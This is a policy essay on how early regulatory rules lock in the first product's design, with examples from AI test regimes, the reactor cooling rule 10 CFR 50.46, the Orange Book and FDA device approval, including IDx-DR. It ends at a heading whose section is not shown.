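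Politicians also have reason to leave a bad rule alone, since the difficulties of changing it come early and the benefits go to their successors. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who refused in 1981 to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" with pension finances in 2010. Rule-makers also often make rules hard to reverse on purpose, because they expect their opponents to hold office one day.

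Pierson argues from theory and doesn't estimate how often bad rules survive. Recent American AI policy supports part of his argument. Trump immediately revoked his predecessor's AI order, but the government's 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived in renegotiated form. The testing arrangement already had staff and working relationships, which may have helped it last. A search for lock-in should therefore cover assessors' practices as well as the law.

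### The cost of changing a test regime

A regulator deciding whether to change a test has to compare a one-time cost with gains spread over many years. Those gains have to be discounted because a gain next year is worth slightly less than the same gain today. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the rule that a change is worthwhile if the discounted gains exceed the cost of switching.

Suppose a regulator's test fits only closed models. A better test would save $6 million a year by clearing safe products faster and catching more unsafe ones. The technology changes quickly, so officials expect the new test to be useful for only five years. At a discount rate of 5%, the savings are worth about $26 million today.

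The cost of replacing the old test rises with the number of people who have adopted it. Suppose the cost is $8 million after one year and grows by $8 million every year as more assessors train on the test, laboratories build equipment for it and companies design their paperwork around it. The last column shows the same decision for an official who expects to leave in two years and counts only the gains up to then, about $11 million.

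| Age of the old test | Cost of changing | Net gain over five years | Net gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $8m | $18m | $3m |
| 2 years | $16m | $10m | −$5m |
| 3 years | $24m | $2m | −$13m |
| 4 years | $32m | −$6m | −$21m |
| 5 years | $40m | −$14m | −$29m |

After one year, the change is worthwhile under both calculations. In the second and third years, the public would still gain, but the departing official would not approve the change. From the fourth year on, even a perfectly public-spirited regulator should keep the old test, although everyone agrees that the new one is better.

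The answer depends on how long the new test will last. If it saved $6 million a year forever, the gains would be worth $120 million, and changing would be right in every row. Fast technical progress therefore weakens the case for revision in this example, because it gives a new test less time to recover its cost.

The table also assumes that officials know about the $6 million from the start. A regulator who has seen only one product usually doesn't, because the evidence comes from later products with different designs. If the first of those takes four years to appear, officials learn what is wrong with the test just as it becomes too expensive to replace.

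### QWERTY and its critics

The most famous example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the 1860s and 1870s, when Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys so that his typewriter's metal typebars would jam less often. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals had already designed machines without typebars, and some used a more sensible keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

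Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and people learned it on QWERTY from the beginning. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining a typist was expensive, while building a machine with a different keyboard was getting cheaper, so the makers of other machines switched to QWERTY. By about 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars were offering the layout, even though their machines had no engineering need for it.

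Something similar could happen with an AI test. A developer can add a safeguard classifier to a product fairly quickly, but a regulator would need years to retrain its assessors to judge a model protected in some other way. Developers will therefore tend to adapt their products to what the assessors already know how to judge. This is sensible for each developer, but together their choices look like agreement that the classifier is the right safeguard.

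David believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He thought ordinary employers didn't do the same because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm. That risk could explain why employers were reluctant to pay for long training, but few typists would leave within ten days. Either the Navy's figure was too optimistic or employers had another reason not to retrain their typists.

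The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, call the QWERTY case "highly problematic" and also criticize the theory behind it. In one of Arthur's numerical examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, so everyone ends up with A, although B would be better for all of them if more than thirty people used it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this depends on what the adopters know. If they know the payoffs and expect many others to adopt, they can choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A was not an avoidable mistake. If only a few people know, they can profit, for instance by buying the rights to B and paying early users to take it. In their version with two competing towns and 100 incoming firms, the owner of the worse site could afford at most 1,450 in inducements, and the owner of the better one up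 to 2,090.

In their main historical case, the first product lost. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS recorders, which used a larger cassette and could record for longer, arrived in 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months. In Arthur's terms, buyers cared so much about recording time that (*b* − *a*)/*s* was large, and Betamax's lead wasn't long enough.

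Other researchers have also doubted that markets get stuck with bad products. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its foreign variants efficiently met the needs and solved the technical problems of their time. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of participants staying with an inferior product and concluded that "the danger lies more in the minds of theorists".

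These arguments apply poorly to regulation, though they are good reasons to be sceptical about lock-in among consumers. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on ownership as the remedy, but nobody owns a better safety test the way a company owns a video format. A developer with an unusual design has a reason to pay for a better test, but every rival with a similar design would benefit without paying. Pierson makes the same objection about institutions in general, which private investors can't patent. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their own claim in a later encyclopedia article, writing that allegations of lock-in to inferior outcomes lack empirical support in private markets, but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

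### When persistence is a regulator's fault

They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, and this distinction is the most useful part of their critique for judging a regulator. In all three, an early choice shapes later ones.

In first-degree path dependence, the early choice does no harm. For example, a regulator might pick one of two equally good test formats, which everyone then uses. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people knew enough to choose a better option and could feasibly have done so, but didn't.

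Suppose officials require every model to have a safeguard classifier because it is the only protection shown to work. Five years later, researchers demonstrate that filtering dangerous material out of the training data works equally well. The rule has kept some safe products off the market, which is a loss, but the officials made a reasonable decision given the evidence they had. Criticism of that decision would be much stronger if the researchers had published their evidence before officials wrote the rule and testing for it had been affordable.

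Only third-degree cases support strong criticism of a regulator, because in the other two degrees no better decision was available. The critic has to show what officials knew or could have found out, and that the better rule was worth its cost, including the cost of switching. An encyclopedia entry hosted by FindLaw includes these conditions in its definition of lock-in, which covers only cases where people know of a better alternative and could switch to it fairly cheaply. That definition is narrower than the one used so far, under which a rule can be locked in because it is expensive to leave.

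A second-degree error can become a third-degree one. Once the evidence about training data is public, officials know about the alternative, and the error is avoidable if the benefit of switching still exceeds the cost. In the invented example above, a regulator who knows about the better test but keeps the old one in the second or third year makes a third-degree error, while one who first hears of it in the fourth year does not.

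This standard is too lenient on regulators in one respect. Officials who write a rule from a single product may not know which of its features will prove unnecessary, but they know they have seen only one product and can predict that they will learn something from later ones. If they ignored an easy way to keep the rule open to revision, they made an avoidable mistake, even though they could not have foreseen the particular flaw.

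Pierson adds that second-degree cases matter for reasons other than blame. Anyone explaining why a country's rules look as they do needs to know about them, and a developer whose safe product can't win approval loses just as much whether or not the regulator was at fault.

### How a rule can age unnoticed

A regulator can act on a better alternative only if it notices that the present rule is failing. The model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) helps explain why it might not notice. The locked-in party in the model is the deployer, a company that has built a vendor's AI into its operations and can't easily leave.

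The vendor decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on reducing the risk of harm. Customers will buy only if the system meets a minimum level of openness, which is fixed in the model. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The regulator can penalise harm only when there is evidence of it, and evidence is more likely when the system is more open or the deployer monitors it more closely.

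From these assumptions, Burnat and Davidson derive that the vendor will meet only the minimum requirement, because further openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely. The deployer has little reason to monitor if it can neither threaten to leave nor win compensation. Less monitoring produces less evidence, so the vendor faces smaller expected penalties and spends less on safety. Burnat and Davidson call this result proxy compliance, in which the vendor satisfies the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

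In the worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and society does best if the risk is removed entirely. The minimum openness is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Deployer's monitoring | Vendor's risk reduction | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch vendor, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
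| Easier to switch, strong independent audit | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The vendor's openness is 0.2 in all three rows, so a regulator who checked only whether vendors met the minimum would see no difference between the safest setting and the most dangerous. Strong independent audits work in the model even when switching is hard, because they produce evidence without the deployer's help. Burnat and Davidson caution that an audit done for show would add very little.

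The numbers are illustrative, and the model covers one vendor at one moment. It also can't explain why a regulator keeps an outdated rule, because its minimum is a fixed input. But it does indicate how much harm keeping one might do. If officials took the minimum from the first product's documentation, later vendors would have no reason to exceed it. Raising the model's minimum from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of harm in the first row from 0.37 to about 0.25, a slightly larger reduction than making it easier to switch vendors. Officials who never tried the higher minimum would have to rely on compliance records in which every vendor passed.

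## When a rule assumes one technology

Executive Order 14409 is too recent to show whether a first calibration persists, but two other American rules are old enough. The emergency-cooling rule for nuclear reactors dates from 1974 and names the alloys that surround the fuel. The Defense Department's Orange Book, a set of criteria for secure computers, came out in 1983 and assumed a single large machine that held military secrets.

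### How light water became the standard reactor

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, however, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used the theory of increasing returns to explain why light water became the dominant reactor technology. The US Navy adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines, which need compact reactors. This gave light water a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors, and it was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready. Civilian operators therefore inherited a technology chosen for submarines, even though power stations on land have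 plenty of room and don't need compact reactors.

Cowan also writes that light water reactors are considered inferior to other technologies. That is harder to establish than the Navy's head start, because nobody knows how well the other designs would have worked after the same amount of development.

### What the cooling rule measures

The fuel in a light-water reactor consists of uranium oxide pellets inside long metal tubes, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the chain reaction stops. Zirconium, the main metal in the tubes, then reacts with steam:

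Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction releases heat and flammable hydrogen, and the metal becomes brittle as it absorbs oxygen. When emergency pumps flood the core with cold water, the brittle tubes may shatter and spill fuel into a heap that is hard to cool.

The rule, 10 CFR 50.46, sets five criteria that a reactor must meet in a calculated accident. The limits in the table come from eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. The last column shows how closely each limit is tied to zirconium.

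| Criterion | Limit | Tie to zirconium |
|---|---|---|
| Cladding temperature | 2,200°F (about 1,204°C) | Close: zirconium reacts faster with steam as it heats up |
| Cladding oxidation | 17% of the tube wall | Close: oxygen makes zirconium brittle |
| Hydrogen | 1% of what the cladding around the fuel could produce | Close: the hydrogen comes from the reaction with steam |
| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it | None |
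| Long-term cooling | Temperature stays acceptably low while decay heat lasts | None |

For a tube wall 0.6 mm thick, the oxidation limit allows steam to convert about 0.1 mm of the metal.

*Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) explains that the temperature and oxidation limits were surrogates for whether water could cool the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later recounted that regulators concluded in 1973 that the best way to ensure the tubes stayed intact was to keep the zircaloy ductile. The resulting limits are therefore based on how one family of alloys fails. For a steel or ceramic tube, the 2,200°F limit might be too strict or too lenient.

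The rule's opening sentence is narrower still, covering only light-water reactors with uranium oxide pellets in "cylindrical zircaloy or ZIRLO cladding". Zircaloy is a family of zirconium-tin alloys. ZIRLO is a proprietary alloy from the American reactor maker Westinghouse, and the NRC added it to the rule in 1992.

### How a plant gets permission to use M5

The French company Framatome makes a competing alloy, M5, from zirconium and niobium. The rule makes no provision for it, so an operator that wants to use M5 needs an exemption. The request goes roughly like this:

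1. Framatome tests M5 under accident conditions and submits a technical report to the NRC, which many plants can then cite.
2. The plant's operator asks for an exemption from 10 CFR 50.46 and from Appendix K, a companion text whose equation for the reaction between metal and steam presumes zircaloy.
3. NRC staff apply the commission's general exemption rule, 10 CFR 50.12. The law must permit the exemption, which must pose no undue risk to public health and safety and be consistent with national defence and security.
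4. The operator must also show "special circumstances". It can argue that the purpose of the cooling rule is a core that water can cool, and that M5 achieves this purpose although its name is not in the text.
5. Staff compare M5's behaviour with the existing limits. If they are satisfied, the NRC grants the exemption to that operator, and the next operator makes its own request.

M5 therefore has to meet limits that regulators set for zircaloy. This is reasonable for a similar alloy made mostly of the same metal, but a ceramic tube would need new limits and new experiments to support them.

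Exemptions probably also helped the two names survive. Because exemptions let Framatome sell its fuel and operators use it, the wording never did enough damage to force a quick change. But in July 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### Twenty-six years of proposed changes

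In March 2000 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, petitioned the NRC to amend the rule. As the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Acceptance Criteria* (2009) recounts, the petition noted that the rule applied to only two alloys. The commission proposed a voluntary alternative for analysing pipe breaks in *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), and performance-based criteria for the cladding in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014). Staff then drafted a final version of the cladding proposal, but it was still a draft in 2026. On 17 July that year, the rule's official text still named zircaloy and ZIRLO.

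Part of the delay may have been technical. Research had produced new findings about how cladding becomes brittle, and a revision had to address those as well as the names.

The latest attempt, the NRC's July 2026 proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would keep 10 CFR 50.46 and add a voluntary alternative, 10 CFR 50.46a. An operator who chose the alternative would have to show that the fuel stays coolable during the accident and for as long as its decay heat lasts, using limits suited to that fuel. These two requirements closely follow suggestions from Framatome. The NRC would put the temperature and ductility limits for zirconium alloys into guidance, so those limits would still matter to most operators, but a developer with a different material could propose others.

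In one respect, the proposal again calibrates on existing products. Operators must currently plan for a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system, using cautious assumptions. The alternative would allow more realistic assumptions for the very rare breaks above a certain size. To set that size, the NRC asked experts how often pipes of each width would break in typical reactors, found the width at which they estimated one break per 100,000 years of reactor operation, and adjusted it upwards for uncertainty. In pressurised-water reactors, the most common kind, the cutoff falls between the main loop pipes, which are about 30 inches across, and the largest pipe attached to them, usually 12 to 14 inches.

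The experts did not consider newer designs such as Westinghouse's AP1000, which may have different materials and layouts. Under the proposal, the developer of a newer water-cooled design would have to show that the design is similar to reactors licensed to operate at the end of 2015, and justify a break size specific to it. New designs would still be compared with the older fleet, but the NRC at least states which reactors its evidence covers.

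Nieh hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By 28 October, the NRC had completed only one major change to its reactor rules under the presidential order behind the overhaul. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that this change lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes and is unrelated to cladding.

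### What Part 53 changes

Reactors cooled by gas or molten salt have a bigger problem than M5 does, because much of the older rulebook covers accidents and equipment that they don't have. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework for any kind of reactor. The commission affirmed the result, Part 53, on 25 March 2026 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), more than a year before the deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026), and it took effect on 29 April. In its summary of the rule, the NRC (2026) acknowledged that it had developed its existing requirements primarily for light-water reactors.

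Under Part 53, developers can use risk analyses to determine which safety and security requirements their design needs. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), a gas-cooled or molten-salt reactor can go through the process without numerous exemptions, and officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by up to half. But Part 53 is a voluntary alternative to the older rules, so it did not remove the alloy names from 10 CFR 50.46.

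Other light-water assumptions were still in the rules in 2026. Power Magazine describes a formula for decommissioning funds that the NRC developed for large light-water reactors. Under that formula, the owner of a small reactor may have to guarantee more money than dismantling the reactor requires. Since 1997, every new power reactor on a fixed site has also had to meet siting criteria written mainly for large light-water plants, regardless of its size or type. The July proposal would relax both requirements.

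The available cost figures are too broad to isolate the cost of the light-water assumptions, let alone that of the two alloy names. The NRC forecast that its July proposal would save $1.86 billion before discounting, or $802 million at a 7% discount rate, but that total covers 17 measures, including longer licences and earlier construction.

The alloy names clearly meet the first test of lock-in, presence. They also impose a burden, because an M5 user has to make a special request to show that the alloy meets the same limits, but the burden is modest because the NRC can grant the request. The names also meet the persistence test, because they remained in the rule after the NRC had a workable way to judge a third alloy and no longer had a good reason to single out two. This is a mild case of lock-in. The wider light-water rules burdened other designs much more, though some of that burden had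 a safety purpose, because regulators had far less experience with those designs.

The cooling rule didn't cause light-water reactors to dominate. It dates from January 1974, long after the Navy had given the technology its head start, and an American regulation can't explain why pressurised-water reactors also lead construction worldwide. Regulators wrote rules for the reactors that companies were building. Those rules gave companies another reason to keep building the same reactors, but other designs may have failed to find buyers anyway. Part 53 should provide some evidence, because developers of other designs should now make faster progress if licensing was the main obstacle.

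### The computer behind the Orange Book

In the 1960s, organisations began letting many people use one large computer at the same time, an arrangement called time-sharing. This was risky for the military. The Air Force's airlift command wanted people without security clearance to use computers that also handled its occasional classified missions. A Pentagon data centre wanted programmers with Secret clearance to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data.

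Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) traces how these needs shaped the government's idea of a secure computer. Lipner helped review the Orange Book before it came out, so the account is partly an insider's, though a critical one.

Researchers working for the Air Force settled on mandatory security, in which each file has a label, such as Secret, and each user has a clearance. The system blocks anyone whose clearance is too low, even if the file's owner wants to share it. It must also stop a program from copying Secret material into a file that people with lower clearance can read. Under discretionary security, which is how most office computers work, users decide who may see their files.

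The researchers wanted to enforce the labels with a security kernel, a small core that checks every attempt to reach information and is simple enough for experts to analyse completely. The Air Force planned to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the computer maker Honeywell, around such a kernel. The project, called Guardian, lost its funding and ended by 1976, but its ideas survived. In the late 1970s the Defense Department decided to evaluate commercial products against criteria instead of commissioning its own secure systems. When it opened an evaluation centre within the NSA in 1981, it made Roger Schell, who had led the Air Force work, deputy director.

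In 1982 a draft of the criteria and a speech by Schell gave examples of systems that would belong in each class.

| Class | Name | Example from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Any product without an evaluation |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Mature commercial systems, such as Unix |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Security add-ons for IBM's MVS system |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Honeywell's GCOS 3, modified for a military purchase |
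| B2 | Structured protection | Multics, modified for the Pentagon data centre |
| B3 | Security domains | The version of Multics that Project Guardian never finished |
| A1 | Verified design | Honeywell's SCOMP and a few other research or military systems |

The reference products are unusually easy to identify here because the 1982 draft of the Orange Book named examples, although the one for B3 didn't exist. The Defense Department published the final version in August 1983 without the examples, so evaluators had only the general wording to apply. The results surprised some companies. The draft had cited IBM's RACF, an add-on, as a candidate for C2, but it received only C1 in 1984. People at the time thought this was because RACF didn't guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers believed that such a control would slow the system too much.

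### Few systems reached the top

The authors expected companies to begin at C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then move on to the higher classes. Staff at the evaluation centre called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above, Multics at B2 and SCOMP at A1. SCOMP began as a secure minicomputer for connecting users' terminals to the Multics mainframe. Both systems came out of the Air Force programme that had produced the ideas in the book, and both were among the examples in 1982.

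Lipner's figures for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 evaluations, including repeat evaluations of some products. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only 15 were at B2, B3 or A1, mainly because of a lack of customers. The computer maker Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a form of Unix, for personal computers, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

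By then it was clear that commercial customers didn't need mandatory controls and wouldn't use them. Banks have secrets, but they don't usually sort their staff by clearances such as Secret and Top Secret. Even in the military, the model worked well only for some tasks. The Naval Research Laboratory tried applying it to electronic messages and found the resulting system almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting certain programs from the rules, but the exemptions undermined the mathematical guarantee that was the point of the model. The systems also had to block covert channels, indirect ways of leaking information such as the timing of a program's actions. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), a history by MacKenzie and Pottinger, describes eliminating them as infeasible in practice.

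### Networks and the evaluators' habits

Schaefer, one of the book's main contributors, confirms in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers. Lipner describes how this affected a company whose networked product had a different design. The product enforced security with a dedicated microcomputer that ran only software evaluators had examined. It controlled access to files in an unusual way, so the evaluators made the company build a tool that reported access rights in a form they could follow. They also insisted that a separate computer, used only for administration, have an isolated security core, although no outside user or untrusted program could reach it.

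Evaluators also asked for more documents than the book required. By the mid-1980s they wanted detailed design documentation even for C2 and B1, saying they couldn't understand the products without it. Companies hired people to write papers that their own engineers didn't use. A 1988 entry in an online forum for evaluators and companies, which ran on a Multics system, defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

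In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others did. The evaluators' argument was reasonable, since judging a complicated product without knowing its design is risky, but these results did not support it.

The Orange Book scheme also hampered trade. The American centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and companies often had to pass both an American and a European evaluation. In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. At first it kept the heavy documentation and frequent reinterpretations. Its members later concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit and moved to narrower lists of security features, with tests for each. In 2014 the American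 branch decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

The Orange Book meets some tests of lock-in but not others. Its criteria plainly assume a time-sharing computer, and companies with other designs did extra work that brought no evident gain in security. But the demand for mandatory controls weakened within a few years, and by the late 1980s the centre had shifted its attention to C2, which didn't require them. The book itself lasted 16 years. The assessors' habits outlasted it, and evaluations in the 2000s still included extensive design documentation.

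Lipner doesn't estimate the total cost. The nearest figure comes from a 1972 report for the Air Force, which estimated that the lack of secure multilevel computers cost $100 million a year and used this to justify the research. Lipner lists as losses the effort that researchers and companies put into mandatory security, excessive documents and discretionary features that customers never used. The benefits were that most major vendors put their operating systems through C2 evaluation and the controls it required are now common, though companies might have added them anyway.

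The Orange Book was an attempt to create a dominant technology, whereas the nuclear rules followed one that was already dominant. The attempt failed because the government bought too few computers to change what the industry built. In 2014 customers could still buy an updated SCOMP, which Lipner calls the only survivor of the high-security systems.

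## Approval by comparison with an earlier product

In American medical-device law, an earlier product can be the standard for approving a new one, whereas evaluators using the Orange Book compared computers with written criteria. The maker of a new device names a device already on the market, called the predicate, and gets clearance by showing that the new device is equivalent to it.

Congress set up this system in 1976, when it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over medical devices. Class I covers low-risk devices such as toothbrushes, class II covers moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps, and class III covers high-risk ones such as pacemakers. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to supply clinical evidence about that device. Most class II devices go through a lighter review called 510(k), after a section of the law.

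### The two routes

A 510(k) review has four main steps:

1. The maker picks a predicate that companies may legally sell in the United States.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, it must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
3. The FDA decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent" and, if so, clears the new device.
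4. The new device can then serve as a predicate for the next one.

The first device of its kind has nothing to compare itself with. If its risk is low or moderate, its maker can use the De Novo route instead:

1. The maker tries 510(k) and fails, or concludes that no suitable predicate exists. The FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), the rule that governs the route, allows either.
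2. It sends the FDA its evidence, a list of probable risks and a way to reduce each one. If it thinks the device belongs in class II, it also proposes "special controls", according to the eCFR. These are requirements for one type of device, whereas general controls, such as registration and labelling rules, apply to every type.
3. The FDA decides whether general controls are enough, which puts the device in class I, or whether it also needs special controls, which puts it in class II.
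4. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category and writes any special controls into federal regulations.
5. Other companies can then use the first device as a predicate, as the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains. In an order on a wound-treatment device, the FDA (2021) called the 510(k) process that later makers use "less-burdensome".

In the second step, the first company submits a draft of the requirements that its competitors will have to meet. The FDA can change the draft but starts from one company's account of what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

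### IDx-DR and the regulation written for it

In January 2018 the Iowa company IDx asked the FDA to classify IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. A clinic photographs both of a patient's eyes and sends the pictures to the company's server. The software then reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the pictures.

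The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a trial at ten primary care sites of 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx recruited some people with high blood sugar so that the trial would include more serious cases. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and received a single four-hour course. Professional photographers then took more detailed pictures with a different camera, and three expert readers graded those by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

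The company and the FDA had set the targets in advance. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.9–92.9% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.9–93.1% |

These figures cover the 819 people for whom both the software and the expert readers produced a usable result. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the target, so the true sensitivity may be below the target too. The summary separately covers 35 people whose pictures the readers couldn't grade. If all 35 had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target.

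The FDA granted the request on 11 April 2018, 89 days after receiving it, and created a category called "retinal diagnostic software device". Section 886.1100 of eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* lists the special controls as of August 2026. The table compares them with what IDx had done.

| Special control | What IDx had done | How general it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, a cybersecurity process and a full description of the algorithm | Supplied all three | Suits almost any diagnostic software |
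| Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals | Reported them from its trial | Suits most tests that give a yes-or-no answer |
| Data on how results vary with the user and the camera | Photographed 24 people ten times each, with three operators and two cameras | Assumes a separate camera and a person operating it |
| A training programme on taking good pictures, and a test of its effect on users | Ran its four-hour course and tested it | Assumes that users need training |
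| A protocol defining which technical changes could affect safety | Wrote one for future changes to its algorithm | Suits software that its maker keeps updating |
| A warning that the result is only a screening diagnosis and the patient needs follow-up | Designed the product for primary care clinics | Assumes screening, with a specialist elsewhere |

The requirements about cameras and users most clearly reflect IDx-DR. A company that built an automatic booth, in which patients photographed their own eyes, would still have to provide a training programme and test its effect. But the resemblance doesn't prove that the FDA copied IDx, because bad photographs are an obvious danger for any software that reads them. A regulator that had seen five such products might have asked for the same things.

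The regulation also omits several of IDx-DR's distinctive features. The FDA approved the software for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400, but the special controls name no camera. They set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, and they cover retinal diseases in general, although IDx-DR detects only one. A competing product can therefore use another camera without an exemption if its maker provides evidence that it works with that camera. By contrast, the cooling rule for reactors named two alloys, so a third needed an exemption.

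### EyeArt, AEYE-DS and later versions of IDx-DR

Innolitics records that the FDA cleared EyeArt, from the Californian company Eyenuk, on 3 August 2020 under the category created for IDx-DR. EyeArt used IDx-DR as its predicate but worked with Canon cameras. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, by the same route in 2022 and cleared a version for a handheld camera in 2024. Later products therefore did not have to use the same hardware as IDx-DR.

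IDx-DR's accuracy may have had more influence. The regulation sets no minimum accuracy, but a 510(k) applicant must show that its device is as safe and effective as an earlier product, called the predicate. A rival with a sensitivity of 75% would have trouble doing that if its predicate were IDx-DR, which had a sensitivity of 87%. That figure reflects one company's algorithm and one group of patients.

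The same evidence can also support later versions of a product. When IDx, by then called Digital Diagnostics, sought clearance for a modified IDx-DR in 2021, it stated that the changes did not affect clinical performance and referred the FDA to the original trial, according to Innolitics. Reusing a trial saves a company from recruiting another 900 patients for every small change, but it is safe only if the changes are small and someone keeps track of how they add up.

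By the three tests of lock-in, the first product has some presence in the regulation but adds little burden. The regulation is a fairly good example of how officials can learn from one product without requiring others to copy it.

### How long the first company waits

The first company may help shape the rules, but it also has to go through review before they are written. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Dora Stern, found that pioneers in high-risk medical devices spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the companies that followed them.

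An earlier version, in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern 2014), describes the data and method. It covers 847 devices that companies submitted for premarket approval between 1977 and 2007 and that the FDA approved. The devices fell into 249 of the FDA's product codes, which are narrow categories such as drug-eluting stents. For each code, Stern compared the first device with the first one submitted after its approval, which left 342 devices. The calculation adjusted for the company, the medical specialty, the year, any priority review and the company's previous approvals. The 34% is a logarithmic estimate read directly as a percentage, and an exact conversion gives about 40%.

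Stern estimated that tying up capital for those extra months cost $6.7 million or more, about 7% of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. But the pioneer also had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years before the FDA approved a second device. Being first may well have paid off overall, but small firms were less likely to try it. In heart and circulatory devices, the share of financially constrained firms was between 25% and 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. If the same is true elsewhere, regulators will tend to calibrate oversight on products from well-funded companies.

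Stern used heart devices to test whether the delay occurs because officials need time to understand a new technology. This was possible because the FDA sometimes gives a new product code to a variation on something it already knows. For example, it approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984 and assigned some later designs their own codes from 1997. After accounting for whether the underlying technology was new, Stern found that the first device in a new code took 5.3 to 7.2 months longer, with no detectable additional delay from novel technology.

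Written criteria shortened reviews. Stern studied nine kinds of device for which the FDA had published guidance after approving several products, and found that review times then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. For drug-eluting stents, the average fell from 15.4 months to 8.8, although only nine stents were involved. The FDA published the stent guidance in 2008, after receiving five applications and approving four.

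One argument for early calibration is that competitors benefit from knowing what a regulator wants, even if the requirements partly reflect another company's product. If officials had written the stent guidance after only one product, the makers of the next few stents might have saved months, but the criteria would have come from a single design.

The study covers only high-risk devices that won approval, so it provides little evidence about products that companies abandoned, and it does not measure the De Novo and 510(k) routes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison of those two routes. Among AI devices authorised in 2024, the median review took 372 days for De Novo and 151 days for 510(k). The gap of just over seven months is close to Stern's figure, but probably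 by coincidence, because the medians are not adjusted for differences between the devices. IDx-DR's 89-day review was much shorter than either median.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

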